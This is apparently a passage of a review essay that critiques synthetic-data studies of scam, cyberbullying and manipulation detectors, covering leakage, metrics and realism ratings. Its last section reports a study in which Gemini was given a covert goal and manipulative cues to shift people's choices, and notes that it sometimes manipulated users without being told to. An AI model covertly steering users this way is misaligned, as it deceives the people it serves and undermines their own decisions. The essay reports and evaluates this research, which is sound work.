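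### Variants of one seed in training and validation

Tan and colleagues trained on 812 of the conversations and kept 90 for validation. They don't mention keeping the variants of a seed together when they split the data. If they chose the 90 at random, almost all of them had relatives in the training set. A conversation from a family of ten would have, on average, eight of its nine relatives there. The numbers also fit a split in which the 90 validation conversations are the seeds themselves, and all their surviving variants are in the training set.

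This kind of overlap is called leakage, because information about the test reaches the model during training. For example, a recruiter in one seed might offer a data job and then ask for a $300 application fee, with the recruiter named Lena in one variant and Marcus in another. A model trained on Lena's version can predict Marcus's request by memorizing the plot, without learning anything that would help with a fake landlord who wants a deposit. Its validation score would partly measure this memorization and so overstate how well it handles new scams. Researchers can prevent this by dividing the seeds before generating any variants, such as into 81 for training and nine for validation.

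The validation test used a text-encoding model to turn each predicted reply and the scammer's actual reply into vectors, then measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. ScamGPT-J averaged 0.433, compared with 0.329 for the untuned GPT-J, and scored higher in 80 of the 90 conversations. Some of the gap may come from leakage, which could help only ScamGPT-J. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a soft prompt has little room to store plots, far less than a detector with millions of trainable weights would have.

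Besides allowing leakage, related conversations make the evidence weaker than the researchers' p-value of about 2 in 10 billion suggests. Their significance test assumes 90 independent conversations, but a random draw of 90 would cover only about 59 seeds.

### Trying ScamGPT-J on real chats

A smaller test avoids leakage. Twenty volunteers each supplied three of their own chats, including at least one scam and one legitimate conversation. Half of the 60 chats went to ScamGPT-J and half to the untuned model. The volunteers then judged whether the replies suited the conversation, without knowing which model had written them.

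Volunteers found ScamGPT-J's replies believable in 14 of their 16 scam chats and 4 of their 14 ordinary chats. If a believable reply counts as flagging a chat as a scam, the model's recall was 88 percent and its false-alarm rate 29 percent. With so few chats, the true recall could plausibly be from 64 to 97 percent, and the true false-alarm rate from 12 to 55 percent. The volunteers also knew which chats were scams, which may have influenced what they found believable. Still, ScamGPT-J had some success with real scams after being tuned on synthetic ones.

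The 2025 study repeats these results and adds a trial with 78 people, who each judged eight conversations. Those who saw only the conversation were right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for those who also saw a scam score and a predicted scam reply. Tan and colleagues set the scores by hand from the correct answers and had ChatGPT paraphrase the scammer's actual next message, rather than using ScamGPT-J for either. The trial therefore estimates what people would gain from a detector that is never wrong, but doesn't test whether training on the 902 conversations would produce one.

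### Synthetic versions of bank calls

EARS analyzes conversations from after a scam has begun, when a bank has flagged a payment and an employee phones the customer to ask about it. In the published example, the customer says they paid an electricity bill with $500 of gift cards because someone had threatened to cut off their power. The detector tries to identify the scam while the customer is still talking. It has no access to the scammer's messages beyond what the customer remembers of them.

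The paper's 1,115 conversations are synthetic, as its description of the data shows, although the abstract calls them "real-world". Charm Security, a fraud-prevention company that took part in the study, generated them from real fraud-investigation calls because privacy restrictions prevented it from sharing the originals.

Every turn has a scenario label for the kind of scam, such as a fake job offer, and a tactic label for one of six broader families, such as employment scams or extortion. "Tactic" here doesn't mean a single manipulative move like guilt-tripping. Both labels are "legitimate" until the customer mentions something that points to a scam, which happens around the fourth turn on average in conversations of about 13 turns.

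All 1,115 conversations are about scams. None involves a genuine payment, though banks presumably often find that a payment they query is genuine. EARS can be wrong about an early turn, but the test doesn't measure how often it would flag a genuine payment.

### Active learning on victims' reports

Before EARS learns from conversations, it learns to classify written reports by scam victims and targets. Ma and colleagues collected 102,054 of these from Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's public reporting site. Labelling them all by hand would have cost too much, so the group used active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next. Each round went as follows:

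1. A language model drafted a label and picked out the relevant evidence, and people decided on the final label.
2. A program copied the human labels to unlabelled reports with similar text.
3. A classifier trained on the enlarged set and predicted labels for the remaining reports.
4. People labelled the reports on which the classifier was least confident in the next round.

After three rounds, people had labelled 2,413 reports and copying had expanded the training set to 37,569, so people had directly assigned only about 6 percent of the labels. The classifier's accuracy on tactics rose from 87.3 to 89.3 percent, with nearly all the improvement in the second round. The language model's own labels were 84.0 percent accurate on tactics and 67.5 percent on scenarios, so the human checking was worthwhile.

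### From 948 training conversations to 2,277

The group used 948 of the bank conversations for training and 167 for testing. A language model then varied the training conversations, either by rewording each turn in place or by rewriting the whole conversation with a different customer personality, opening and story structure. The counts imply that the model made eight attempts of each kind per conversation.

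A separate model judged whether each result still described the same scam. It accepted 93.1 percent of the reworded conversations but only 60.5 percent of the complete rewrites. The researchers apparently used about 1,330 of the 11,651 accepted versions, for a total of 2,277 conversations including the originals.

This is a stronger safeguard against label drift than MentalMAD's, where the generating model checks its own work. The rejections suggest how common drift becomes when a model can restructure a conversation, although some may have been the judge's mistakes. But the judge checked only the scenario, while EARS also depends on when the evidence appears. If the customer in a rewritten conversation mentions the gift cards two turns earlier, the labels on those two turns may be wrong even though the scenario label is still right.

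### What EARS scored

The table gives macro F1 over all turns. ELECTRA is a small pretrained language model, one of three on which the group built EARS.

| Detector | Tactic | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.649 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5.4, five worked examples | 0.709 | 0.458 |
| ELECTRA, trained on the bank conversations | 0.807 | 0.649 |
| EARS, built on ELECTRA | 0.841 | 0.714 |

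EARS's accuracy was 84.4 percent on tactics and up to 75.2 percent on scenarios. The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours the trained models, because some scenarios, such as fake job offers and unpaid trial work, are hard to tell apart without knowing how the annotators distinguished them, and five examples are too few to cover roughly 20 such distinctions.

EARS identifies the scenario about 57 percent of the time on the turn where evidence first appears. One more turn from the customer adds 11 to 16 percentage points, so a bank employee would benefit from asking another question before acting on the first alert.

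Augmentation raised scenario F1 by 2.2 to 4.2 points, depending on which of the three small models EARS used. Scores vary by roughly that much across different parts of the data anyway, but all three models improved, so the benefit is probably real. More rewriting didn't always help; RoBERTa, for instance, did best with a moderate amount.

Training on the real reports seems to have done little to improve scores on scenarios. Small models that were apparently not trained on them scored 0.649 to 0.662, while those that were scored 0.649 to 0.658 before augmentation. The two setups may differ in other ways, but these figures don't support the paper's claim that knowledge from the reports transfers to conversations.

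It is also unclear how the researchers kept related conversations from being split between training and test data. They give a fixed split of 948 and 167 but report scores from five-fold cross-validation, where each test part would normally have 223 conversations. If they generated the variants once and reused them across folds, the training data could include conversations related to some of those in the test part. Generating variants separately from each fold's training part would prevent this. The same problem could arise among the original conversations if Charm Security wrote several of them from one real call.

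Even with a perfect split between training and test data, the same process generates both sets of conversations. A real customer may be embarrassed, hide part of the story or talk for much longer than the detector can read. Ma and colleagues argue that a bank could run EARS on its own calls without sharing any customer data. The bank could also test EARS on those calls and publish only the scores.

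### ConScamBench-278 and its eighteen written scams

Adnan and colleagues tested their detector on ConScamBench-278, which has 128 scams of eight kinds and 150 harmless conversations. Of the scams, 110 are real and come from public scam reports, anti-fraud archives and scam-baiting forums, with names and contact details replaced. ChatGPT 5.4 wrote the other 18 to be difficult cases, in which the scammer stays coherent for longer and makes no suspicious request until the target trusts them. The researchers reviewed these and edited some. Of the harmless conversations, 135 come from existing collections of human dialogue, and the researchers wrote the other 15, which look like scams but turn out to be innocent.

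The detector consists of prompted instances of the open model DeepSeek V3.1 that share a running summary of the conversation. It wasn't trained on scams, so leakage between variants can't affect it. The researchers also fixed all prompts and settings before the final test. They also tested the detector on LoveFraud02, a set of 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters, and on 76 harmless conversations they wrote to resemble the start of a scam.

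| Conversations | Number | Flagged as scams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real scams in ConScamBench-278 | 110 | 108 |
| Scams written by ChatGPT | 18 | 18 |
| Real romance frauds in LoveFraud02 | 83 | 83 |
| Harmless conversations in ConScamBench-278 | 150 | 4 |
| Further harmless conversations resembling scams | 76 | 5 |

The 18 scams that ChatGPT wrote to be difficult were no harder to catch than the real ones, but 18 is too few to show that they were easier. A detector that catches 98 percent of scams would catch all 18 about 70 percent of the time. One of the two missed scams reads like a chat between acquaintances and ends before anyone mentions money. The other stops soon after a supposed wrong number. Real collections include unfinished scams like these, while a model asked to write a scam will usually include the scam attempt itself.

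Adnan and colleagues warn that results can be too optimistic when a language model both writes part of a benchmark and does the detecting. A model asked to write a romance scam will include the features it associates with romance scams, and it may rely on the same associations when detecting them. The risk is greatest when the same model family is used for both. In the main test, ChatGPT wrote the synthetic conversations and DeepSeek did the detecting, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The results on the real scams barely differ from the overall results, so the 18 synthetic conversations can't have inflated them much.

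The real scams were already on public websites, so DeepSeek's own training data may also have included some of them, perhaps from pages that called them scams. Testing on conversations from after the model's training ended would remove this doubt.

The detector flagged all 83 conversations in LoveFraud02, but so would a program that flagged everything, because the dataset contains no harmless conversations. The first alarm typically came at turn 6, though half of the conversations ran to 469 turns or more. Such early detection is impressive if signs of fraud have appeared by then, but worrying if the detector is only reacting to affection from a stranger. The researchers' harmless set doesn't settle this, because none of its eight situations is an ordinary romance.

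The same DeepSeek model caught 48 percent of the romance frauds when given only the last six messages and 98 percent when given the full transcript at once. The second result nearly matched the complete system's, but the model could achieve it only after the conversation had ended.

The four false alarms in ConScamBench-278 were all harmless wrong-number chats, and the researchers attribute them to conversations they designed to look like scams. If all four are among the 15 designed this way, the detector wrongly flagged 27 percent of those and none of the 135 ordinary ones. No false alarms in 135 conversations is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate for ordinary conversations could still be as high as 2.8 percent, too high for screening conversations in which scams are rare.

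### Does training on synthetic scams carry over?

To test transfer directly, researchers would train one detector on synthetic scams and compare its scores on new synthetic scams and on real ones, much as others have done with cyberbullying chats. ScamGPT-J comes closest to this test. However, Tan and colleagues measured similarity to a scammer's reply on the synthetic conversations and believability on the real ones, so the results can't show whether performance drops on real scams.

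In *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four synthetic collections of scam and harmless conversations and tested them on the same collections. A BiGRU, a small and fairly old type of neural network, had an F1 of at least 0.998 on all four. Scores this close to perfect probably mean that the synthetic scams and harmless conversations differ in obvious ways, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on real calls. The researchers also had 932 real conversations between scammers and scam-baiters, but used them for the part of their system that writes replies to scammers. Testing the classifiers on these conversations would have shown how much recall falls on real scams.

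Synthetic conversations aren't always easier to classify, however. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, gave the same prompted models real and synthetic Chinese phone calls and asked for a verdict after every turn. Recall was at least 0.98 on both. Precision was between 0.94 and 1.00 on the real calls, but for four of the five models it fell to between 0.70 and 0.77 on the synthetic ones. The harmless synthetic calls were written to include suspicious words. In one, an airline employee mentioned a payment for changing a flight, and the model raised an alarm. When models read the complete call before deciding, precision on the synthetic set was at least 0.95.

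Nobody trained a detector in that study, so it doesn't measure transfer. But it shows that a gap between scores on real and synthetic calls can depend as much on the harmless calls as on the scams. The real harmless calls came from public video sites and may have been unusually easy to recognise as harmless. A researcher who finds no drop from synthetic to real data should therefore check whether the real test was easier.

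*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) turns online summaries of fraud cases into both fraudulent and lawful calls set in the same situation. Each monthly test set has 600 fraudulent and 300 lawful calls. Some detectors still relied on fraud being the more common answer, or gave nearly every call the same verdict. A detector that always answered "fraud" would be right two thirds of the time, so the paper recommends reporting these failures alongside accuracy.

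Starting from real cases doesn't guarantee a varied collection. *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025) converted transcripts of real calls into synthetic recordings, but the original fraud calls followed a fairly narrow range of patterns. It therefore also used language models to write calls for further combinations of eight types of fraud and seven everyday situations. These added calls broaden the training data but have the weakest link to real cases.

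For *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025), researchers wrote 35 scam calls by hand from the patterns of known cases instead of using ChatGPT's, which they found too crude and unrealistic. Today's models would probably do better, but hand-written calls, like generated ones, need testing against real calls.

Access to real calls remains the main obstacle. TeleAntiFraud-28k's public release contains only its synthetic parts, and *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on that release, defers validation on real recordings until legal barriers are removed. Lochstampfor and Roy likewise list real transcripts as future work for COVA-X. Holders of real recordings could test other groups' detectors on them without releasing them, then report the results, including how many lawful calls each detector flagged.

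## Cyberbullying chats: machine-written data compared with data from people

A group based at Dublin City University had language models write cyberbullying chats from scenarios that schoolchildren had already acted out. The group trained classifiers on the models' chats and tested them on the children's, a transfer test that scam research still lacks. It also compared the two kinds of chat feature by feature and asked readers how realistic each seemed.

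### What bullying shares with manipulation

The group defines cyberbullying as repeated, intentional aggression with an imbalance of power. A bully may want nothing from the victim except distress, so much bullying isn't manipulation. The two overlap when bullies apply pressure, for example by threatening to exclude someone or telling a victim who objects that they can't take a joke. *BullyBench* (Verma, Natarajan Kalaivendan et al., 2025), a collection of chats written with Irish teenagers, classes instigation, shaming and gaslighting as covert influence within bullying.

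In bullying, as in manipulation, a message's meaning can also depend on earlier messages. Annotators for *BullyBench* labelled messages as covertly aggressive, openly aggressive or neither. Those who saw two earlier messages disagreed about covert versus open aggression 96 times, while those who saw five disagreed 50 times. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the difference may be due to the annotators.

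But bullying is usually more overt than manipulation. General insults make up about 42 percent of the bullying in the children's chats, and a detector can often spot an insult from one message, whereas polite manipulation has no such obvious cue. Less explicit bullying is also harder to label. When OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the children's messages, its F1 was 0.71 for insults to relatives but 0.11 for defamation.

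### Ten chats by pupils playing roles

The children's chats, which the group calls "authentic" in its papers, are role-play from a 2018 project. Sprugnoli and colleagues had Italian pupils act out bullying on WhatsApp, each as a victim, a bully or a supporter of one side. The English translation contains ten chats with 2,192 messages, of which human annotators labelled 664 (30.3 percent) as harmful.

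There are four scenarios: a shy boy invites classmates to his ballet performance, a top student reports classmates for bringing cigarettes to school, a parent's complaint leads to extra homework, and a video of a shy student dancing awkwardly spreads online. The four ballet chats contain nearly half the messages.

Verma and colleagues argue that scripted role-play lacks conversational realism and can distress the children who take part. A pupil told to play a bully may also exaggerate, or hold back in front of classmates. Comparisons with these chats therefore measure how closely a model's output matches translated role-play, which may differ from real bullying.

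For *SynBullying*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) had three models, all now well out of date, write 40 chats each: GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each chat, they gave the model eleven characters (one victim, two bullies and four supporters for each side) and one of the four scenarios, and asked for realistic bullying with plenty of swearing. The model wrote every character's messages. GPT-4o then read the whole chat and labelled each message as harmful or harmless.

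### Training on models' chats and testing on pupils'

Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) reported the first training results in *Synthetic vs. Gold*. They trained BERT, a small 2018 model also appearing in ChatbotManip, to classify messages as harmful or harmless.

| Training data | Accuracy on pupils' messages |
| --- | --- |
| Pupils' chats with human labels | 81.5% |
| Pupils' chats with a language model's labels | 79.1% |
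| Llama's chats | up to 75.8% |
| GPT-4o's chats | about 70% |
| Grok's chats | 52–54% |
| None (always answer "harmless") | 69.7% |

A classifier that always answered "harmless" would score 69.7 percent. Training on the pupils' chats raises the score to 81.5 percent, a gain of 11.8 points, and training on Llama's raises it to 75.8 percent, a gain of 6.1 points. The published abstract describes the two scores as close, but the gain from Llama's chats is about half as large. Training on GPT-4o's chats adds almost nothing.

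Accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of errors the weaker classifiers made. A classifier with 70 percent accuracy may flag almost nothing, while one with 54 percent may catch most harmful messages but also flag many harmless ones. *SynBullying* also reports F1 on the harmful class, which helps distinguish these cases. The last two columns below are estimates based on the accuracy, the F1 and the 664 harmful messages.

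| Training data | Accuracy | F1, harmful class | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils' chats | 80.7% | 0.682 | 68% | 14% |
| Llama's chats | 71.9% | 0.534 | 53% | 20% |
| Grok's chats | 57.7% | 0.505 | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-4o's chats | 53.7% | 0.490 | 73% | 55% |
| None (flag everything) | 30.3% | 0.465 | 100% | 100% |

All three synthetic sets produced poor classifiers. The best had an F1 only 0.07 above the 0.465 that flagging every message would give. Macro F1 works out at about 0.77 for the classifier trained on the pupils' chats, 0.67 for the one trained on Llama's, 0.57 for Grok's and 0.53 for GPT-4o's, compared with about 0.48 for tossing a coin for each message.

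The two studies differ most on GPT-4o, whose chats produced a classifier with about 70 percent accuracy in the earlier study and 54 percent in *SynBullying*. The studies used different synthetic sets. The earlier one had 8,260 messages from Llama, for example, and *SynBullying* has 3,300. The earlier GPT-4o classifier may also have flagged far fewer messages, since a classifier that rarely flags anything will score about 70 percent whatever it has learned. Llama ranks first in both studies, but GPT-4o ranks above Grok in the earlier one and below it in *SynBullying*, because Grok's accuracy was similar in both.

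Mixing the two kinds of chat has not helped much either. The first version of *Synthetic vs. Gold*, from February 2025, reported in its abstract that combining them worked better than human data alone, but the latest version leaves mixing to future work. In *SynBullying*, adding Llama's chats to the pupils' chats raised F1 from 0.682 to 0.687, while adding Grok's lowered it to 0.677 and GPT-4o's to 0.658. Llama's chats raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 11 of 2,192 messages.

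### Using a model to label instead of write

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, accuracy was 2.4 points lower when a model labelled the pupils' messages than when people did. It was at least 5.7 points lower when messages written by Llama replaced the pupils' own. Models seem to be better at labelling children's messages than at imitating them.

However, a model's labels contain many errors. Kazemi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the human ones and found that it recognised 548 of the 664 harmful messages but also marked 249 of the 1,528 harmless ones as harmful. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.63, compared with 0.69 between two human annotators in an earlier project. The group uses that earlier figure as a benchmark, but the project predates these chats, so it must have used other messages.

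GPT-4o also labelled the synthetic chats, so some of the classifiers' errors on the pupils' messages may come from its labels. But if model labels lower scores by only a couple of points, most of the shortfall must come from the text of the synthetic chats.

For a school or platform that already holds unlabelled messages, having a model label them therefore looks like a better first step than having it write new ones. People could then check a sample of the labels. This doesn't help researchers who have no access to private messages, which is the usual reason for generating synthetic ones.

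### How to measure the difference between two sets of chats

Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared *SynBullying* with the pupils' chats in more detail. Several of their measures are simple shares, calculated separately for each role:

- Role share: how many of a chat's messages come from bullies, victims and each side's supporters.
- Power acts: the share of a role's messages that give a command or make an accusation.
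- Repair: the share that apologise or defend someone.
- Humour: the share that joke, including mockery and sarcasm.
- Profanity: how often a role swears.

A GPT model identified the power acts, repair and humour, so those figures depend on its accuracy. The researchers used a word list to find profanity and a classifier called ToxicBERT to score each message's toxicity from 0 to 1. To measure escalation, they divided every chat into 20 equal parts and averaged the toxicity in each.

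They summarised many of the differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two sets of proportions, p and q. It first averages them into a mixture, m, and then measures how far each set is from that mixture:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

The result is 0 if the two sets of proportions are identical and about 0.69 if no category appears in both. It roughly measures how much you could learn about which dataset a message came from by looking only at its category, such as its writer's role.

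Two sets of chats can differ noticeably even when the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them is low. Victims' supporters account for 29 percent of messages in the pupils' chats and 43 percent in GPT-4o's, while bullies account for 29 percent and 18 percent. A reader would probably notice the shift towards defending the victim, but the JSD for role shares is only 0.014.

JSD also doesn't measure overall amounts. If every role in a synthetic chat swore four times as often as in the pupils' chats, each role's share of the swearing would be the same and the JSD would be 0. Grok has the lowest JSD of the three models for profanity, at 0.007, even though its bullies swear far more than the pupils playing bullies.

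### Suppression, exaggeration and blurred roles

| | Pupils | GPT-4o | Grok | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All messages scored as toxic | 19.2% | 2.0% | 39.8% | 15.4% |
| Bullies' messages with profanity | 8.7% | under 2% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| Bullies' messages with humour | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Victims' supporters' messages with repair | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Victims' supporters' messages with humour | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

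GPT-4o left out most of the abuse. The profanity rates in *SynBullying* imply about a dozen swear words in all 4,770 of its messages, compared with about 140 in the pupils' 2,192. Grok, by contrast, produced twice the pupils' share of toxic messages and more than four times as many bullies' messages containing profanity.

The bullies in Llama's chats seem to match those in the pupils' chats almost exactly on profanity when it is measured as a share of messages. The 2026 paper defines its profanity rates as swear words per 100 words, but they fit the earlier dataset's figures only if they are shares of messages. Llama's and Grok's messages are nearly twice as long as the pupils', so each has more room for a swear word. Per word, Llama's chats contain a third as much swearing as the pupils', and Grok's contain 1.7 times as much. Llama's close match for bullies therefore results from milder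 language in longer messages.

Llama also made the roles less distinct. Pupils playing the bully's supporters swore in 7.6 percent of messages, almost as often as those playing bullies. The supporters in Llama's chats swore in only 3.0 percent, closer to the 1.9 percent for its victims. Llama's bullies and victims also differed less than those played by pupils in how often they gave commands or made accusations.

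In other respects, the models made the roles too distinct. Pupils playing the victim's supporters defended someone or apologised in about a quarter of their messages, compared with 71 to 99 percent for the models. The pupils had been assigned roles too, but those asked to support the victim still joked, changed the subject or attacked the bullies. They gave commands or made accusations in 20 percent of their messages, compared with 9 percent for the pupils playing bullies.

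All three models used less humour than the pupils. This may matter more for manipulation research than the swearing does, because a joke lets a bully hurt someone and then deny having meant it. A detector trained on these chats would have few examples of this tactic to learn from.

Toxicity in the pupils' chats started fairly high, at 0.23 to 0.26, peaked again around the middle and fell to about 0.13 by the end, rather than escalating steadily. Llama came closest to these levels, but GPT-4o's toxicity rose and fell most like the pupils', with a correlation of 0.55 compared with Llama's 0.49. Grok's correlation was −0.33, so its toxicity tended to rise where the pupils' fell, although its JSD was almost as low as Llama's.

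With only ten human chats, some of these peaks may be due to chance. Comparing five of the pupils' chats with the other five would show how much two sets of human chats normally differ. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a JSD of 0.006 is small or a correlation of 0.5 is good.

### How safety training reaches the detector

Kazemi and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's mildness to safety training, in which developers train a model to refuse or soften abusive text. This is plausible, but they could not compare GPT-4o with a version without that training. The prompt asked for a lot of swearing, so Grok's excess may also come from following it more closely than the other models did.

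Safety training can distort a dataset even when the model agrees to write it, because the model can soften the chats. A softened chat is labelled as bullying although it contains little or no bullying, and this is harder to notice than an outright refusal.

GPT-4o marked 34.5 percent of the messages in its own chats as harmful, close to the 36.4 percent it marked in the pupils' chats. *SynBullying* therefore gives GPT-4o its top rating for realistic "harm intensity", level with Llama. But this rating is based on the share of messages marked harmful, so it doesn't measure how harmful they are. ToxicBERT scored only 2 percent of GPT-4o's messages as toxic.

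A classifier trained on these chats learns to treat fairly mild messages as harmful. That would explain why it wrongly flagged about 55 percent of the pupils' harmless messages. A generator that suppresses abuse can therefore produce an oversensitive detector, though one might expect the detector to miss too much abuse.

The reverse test fits this explanation. A classifier trained on the pupils' chats had an F1 of 0.379 on GPT-4o's chats, which implies that it caught only about 28 percent of the messages labelled harmful. Kazemi and colleagues consider this a blind spot and recommend using GPT-4o's chats to expose such blind spots. Some of the missed messages may be subtle bullying, but others may be harmless messages that GPT-4o mislabelled. People would have to label the messages to find out.

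These distortions are specific to the models and will change with new ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that synthetic abuse data can reproduce or amplify a model's biases, and calls for careful validation before training on it. Softening may affect polite manipulation less. GPT-4o was one of the models used to generate ChatbotManip, and readers saw manipulation in most of the dialogues meant to contain it.

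### What readers considered realistic

For the 2026 comparison, one social scientist and two computer scientists rated 99 snippets of 20 messages each. The snippets came from nine of the pupils' chats and eight chats by each model. The raters could see the scenario and everyone's role, but not who had written the chat. The last two rows give the average ratings out of 5.

| | Pupils | GPT-4o | Grok | Llama |
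| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snippets judged to contain bullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour is realistic for the roles | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.71 | 4.40 |
| Plausible exchange between teenagers | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 4.36 |

Most readers judged that eight of GPT-4o's 24 snippets contained no bullying. This is the clearest finding from the readers because the judgement was yes-or-no and they agreed on it moderately well (kappa of 0.51).

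Llama's realism score of 4.36 is almost equal to the pupils' 4.38, but this is much weaker evidence. With 27 snippets from the pupils and 24 from Llama, the true gap could plausibly be 0.3 points in either direction. The kappa for this question was −0.03, so the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, given how often they used each rating.

Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, and Kazemi and colleagues argue that it is misleading here because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5. They prefer PABAK-OS, a version of kappa adjusted for lopsided ratings, which was 0.861. The adjusted figure shows that the raters found nearly everything plausible.

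It doesn't show that the raters could tell more realistic snippets from less realistic ones. Suppose two raters each toss a coin for every snippet to choose between a 4 and a 5. Their ordinary kappa would be about 0. A version of kappa that treats all five ratings as equally likely by chance, and gives partial credit that falls in proportion to the distance between ratings, would be about 0.69. The raters would appear to agree well even though their answers had nothing to do with the snippets. Ranking the models by realism requires agreement about the differences between snippets, and the near-zero kappa provides no evidence of that.

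In the ratings for roles, Grok's characters scored higher than the pupils' own, although the victims' supporters it wrote defended someone or apologised in 99 percent of their messages and never joked. Readers who know that a character is a supporter may reward behaviour that fits the label, even if children are less consistent. They may therefore rate a stereotype as more realistic than a character written by a pupil.

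Twenty messages are also too few to show how a chat develops. The pupils' chats average 219 messages and Llama's about 83, but readers of short snippets can't see that difference or compare how toxicity changes over a whole chat.

### Realism does not establish usefulness

Llama's chats were rated the most realistic of the synthetic sets and were also the best for training. Of the other two models, readers rated GPT-4o's chats as slightly more realistic than Grok's, but Grok's trained the better classifier in *SynBullying*. Even if the rankings had matched, three models would be too few to establish that realism ratings predict how useful chats are for training.

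Readers rated Llama's chats within 0.02 points of the pupils', but a classifier trained on Llama's chats had an F1 of 0.534 on the pupils' messages, compared with 0.682 for one trained on the pupils' own. Readers can find a chat plausible without noticing, for example, how often its characters say "you". All four roles said it less in every synthetic set than in the pupils' chats, though the translation could account for some of that difference because Italian often omits the pronoun. A classifier learns from regularities like this, and it may also pick up the model's writing style.

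Measured similarity to the pupils' chats doesn't establish that synthetic chats are useful, because the closest model depends on which features a researcher counts. *SynBullying* ranks Llama first for vocabulary and conversational structure, but GPT-4o is closer to the pupils on the length of messages and chats, and Grok is closer on vocabulary size and, very slightly, on how varied its words are. Llama is also the furthest of the three from the pupils in the kinds of bullying it wrote, because it used more sexist insults and attacks on relatives than they did.

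The BERT classifiers read one message at a time, so how a chat escalates can't directly help or mislead them. A manipulation detector usually reads the whole conversation, so it could learn unrealistic patterns from synthetic chats, such as supporters always defending their friend or bullies rarely joking. The training results for bullying may therefore understate how much unrealistic conversations would harm such a detector.

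A small set of human conversations is more useful for testing synthetic data than another round of realism ratings. Ten role-played chats were enough to show that training on synthetic chats alone worked badly, though they can't show how either kind of training would perform on real bullying.

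## Hidden steering in advice: whether detected tactics are what changes people's minds

An adviser with a hidden aim can steer someone even if every message is polite, relevant and accurate, whereas bullying is often obvious from a single message. Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to pay off a loan or open a savings account, and the company running the chatbot earns a commission on the accounts. Researchers could label the conversation by tactic (whether the chatbot used guilt or false urgency), by intent (whether it was pursuing the commission) or by effect (whether the person became keener on the account).

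Most of the detectors described so far learned from labels for tactics or for manipulation in general. In 2026, several groups measured how steering affects people's beliefs and choices. Their results suggest that the tactics in a conversation poorly predict its effect, though some of the conclusions drawn from these results go beyond the evidence.

### Gemini with a covert goal

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. They rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of these conditions:

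- Explicit steering: the chatbot had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: the chatbot had a covert goal but no instructions to use the cues, and it was not allowed to invent misinformation or deceive.
- Control: there was no chatbot, and participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

The eight cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

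Ethics rules limit how adversarial a chatbot can be towards people, so the researchers also ran the simulated conversations mentioned earlier, in which a language model plays the participant. Its instructions set its expertise and resistance each to low or high, giving four simulated participants. The one low in both tends to accept advice, while the one high in both challenges it. Simulation allowed harsher prompts and many more conversations. It also used a different control, a chatbot that simply helped the simulated participant decide.

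An automatic rater, itself a prompted language model, searched the replies about public policy for the eight cues.

| Replies with at least one cue | Human participants | Simulated participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Helpful chatbot with no covert goal | not tested | 1.9% |

Gemini sometimes manipulated without being told to, as the models in ChatbotManip did when asked only to persuade. The simulation ranked the two kinds of steering correctly but more than doubled the rate of cues. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently from people. All four simulated participants had instructions to take an interest in the arguments and ask follow-up questions, which paid participants may not bother to do. Harsher prompts could also have contributed.

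### How reliable the automatic rater was

The researchers tested the rater on replies from synthetic dialogues and from earlier experiments with people. On clear examples labelled by two to five outside experts, it was 94.8 percent accurate, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94.

For a harder test, the researchers collected replies that an earlier version of the rater had flagged, up to 100 for each cue, and had two people without specialist training label them. The rater's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and its precision to 0.70. Experts then labelled a few of these replies and agreed more with the rater (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with the non-experts (−0.05). An alpha of 0.15 is very weak agreement, slightly below the 0.17 among ChatbotManip's raters for negging, so it is weak support for the researchers' view that the rater has learned a fairly stable concept of the cues.

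The rater flagged only 1.9 percent of the helpful chatbot's replies, so even if all of those flags were wrong, it seldom flags neutral advice by mistake. It may wrongly flag honest advocacy more often, because a frightening warning counts as a cue only if it exaggerates or invents the danger, and it's often impossible to tell from a transcript whether it does.

### More manipulation with little extra effect

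The table shows how many participants switched to the side that the chatbot or the cards promoted, out of those who had started on the other side.

| Topic | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

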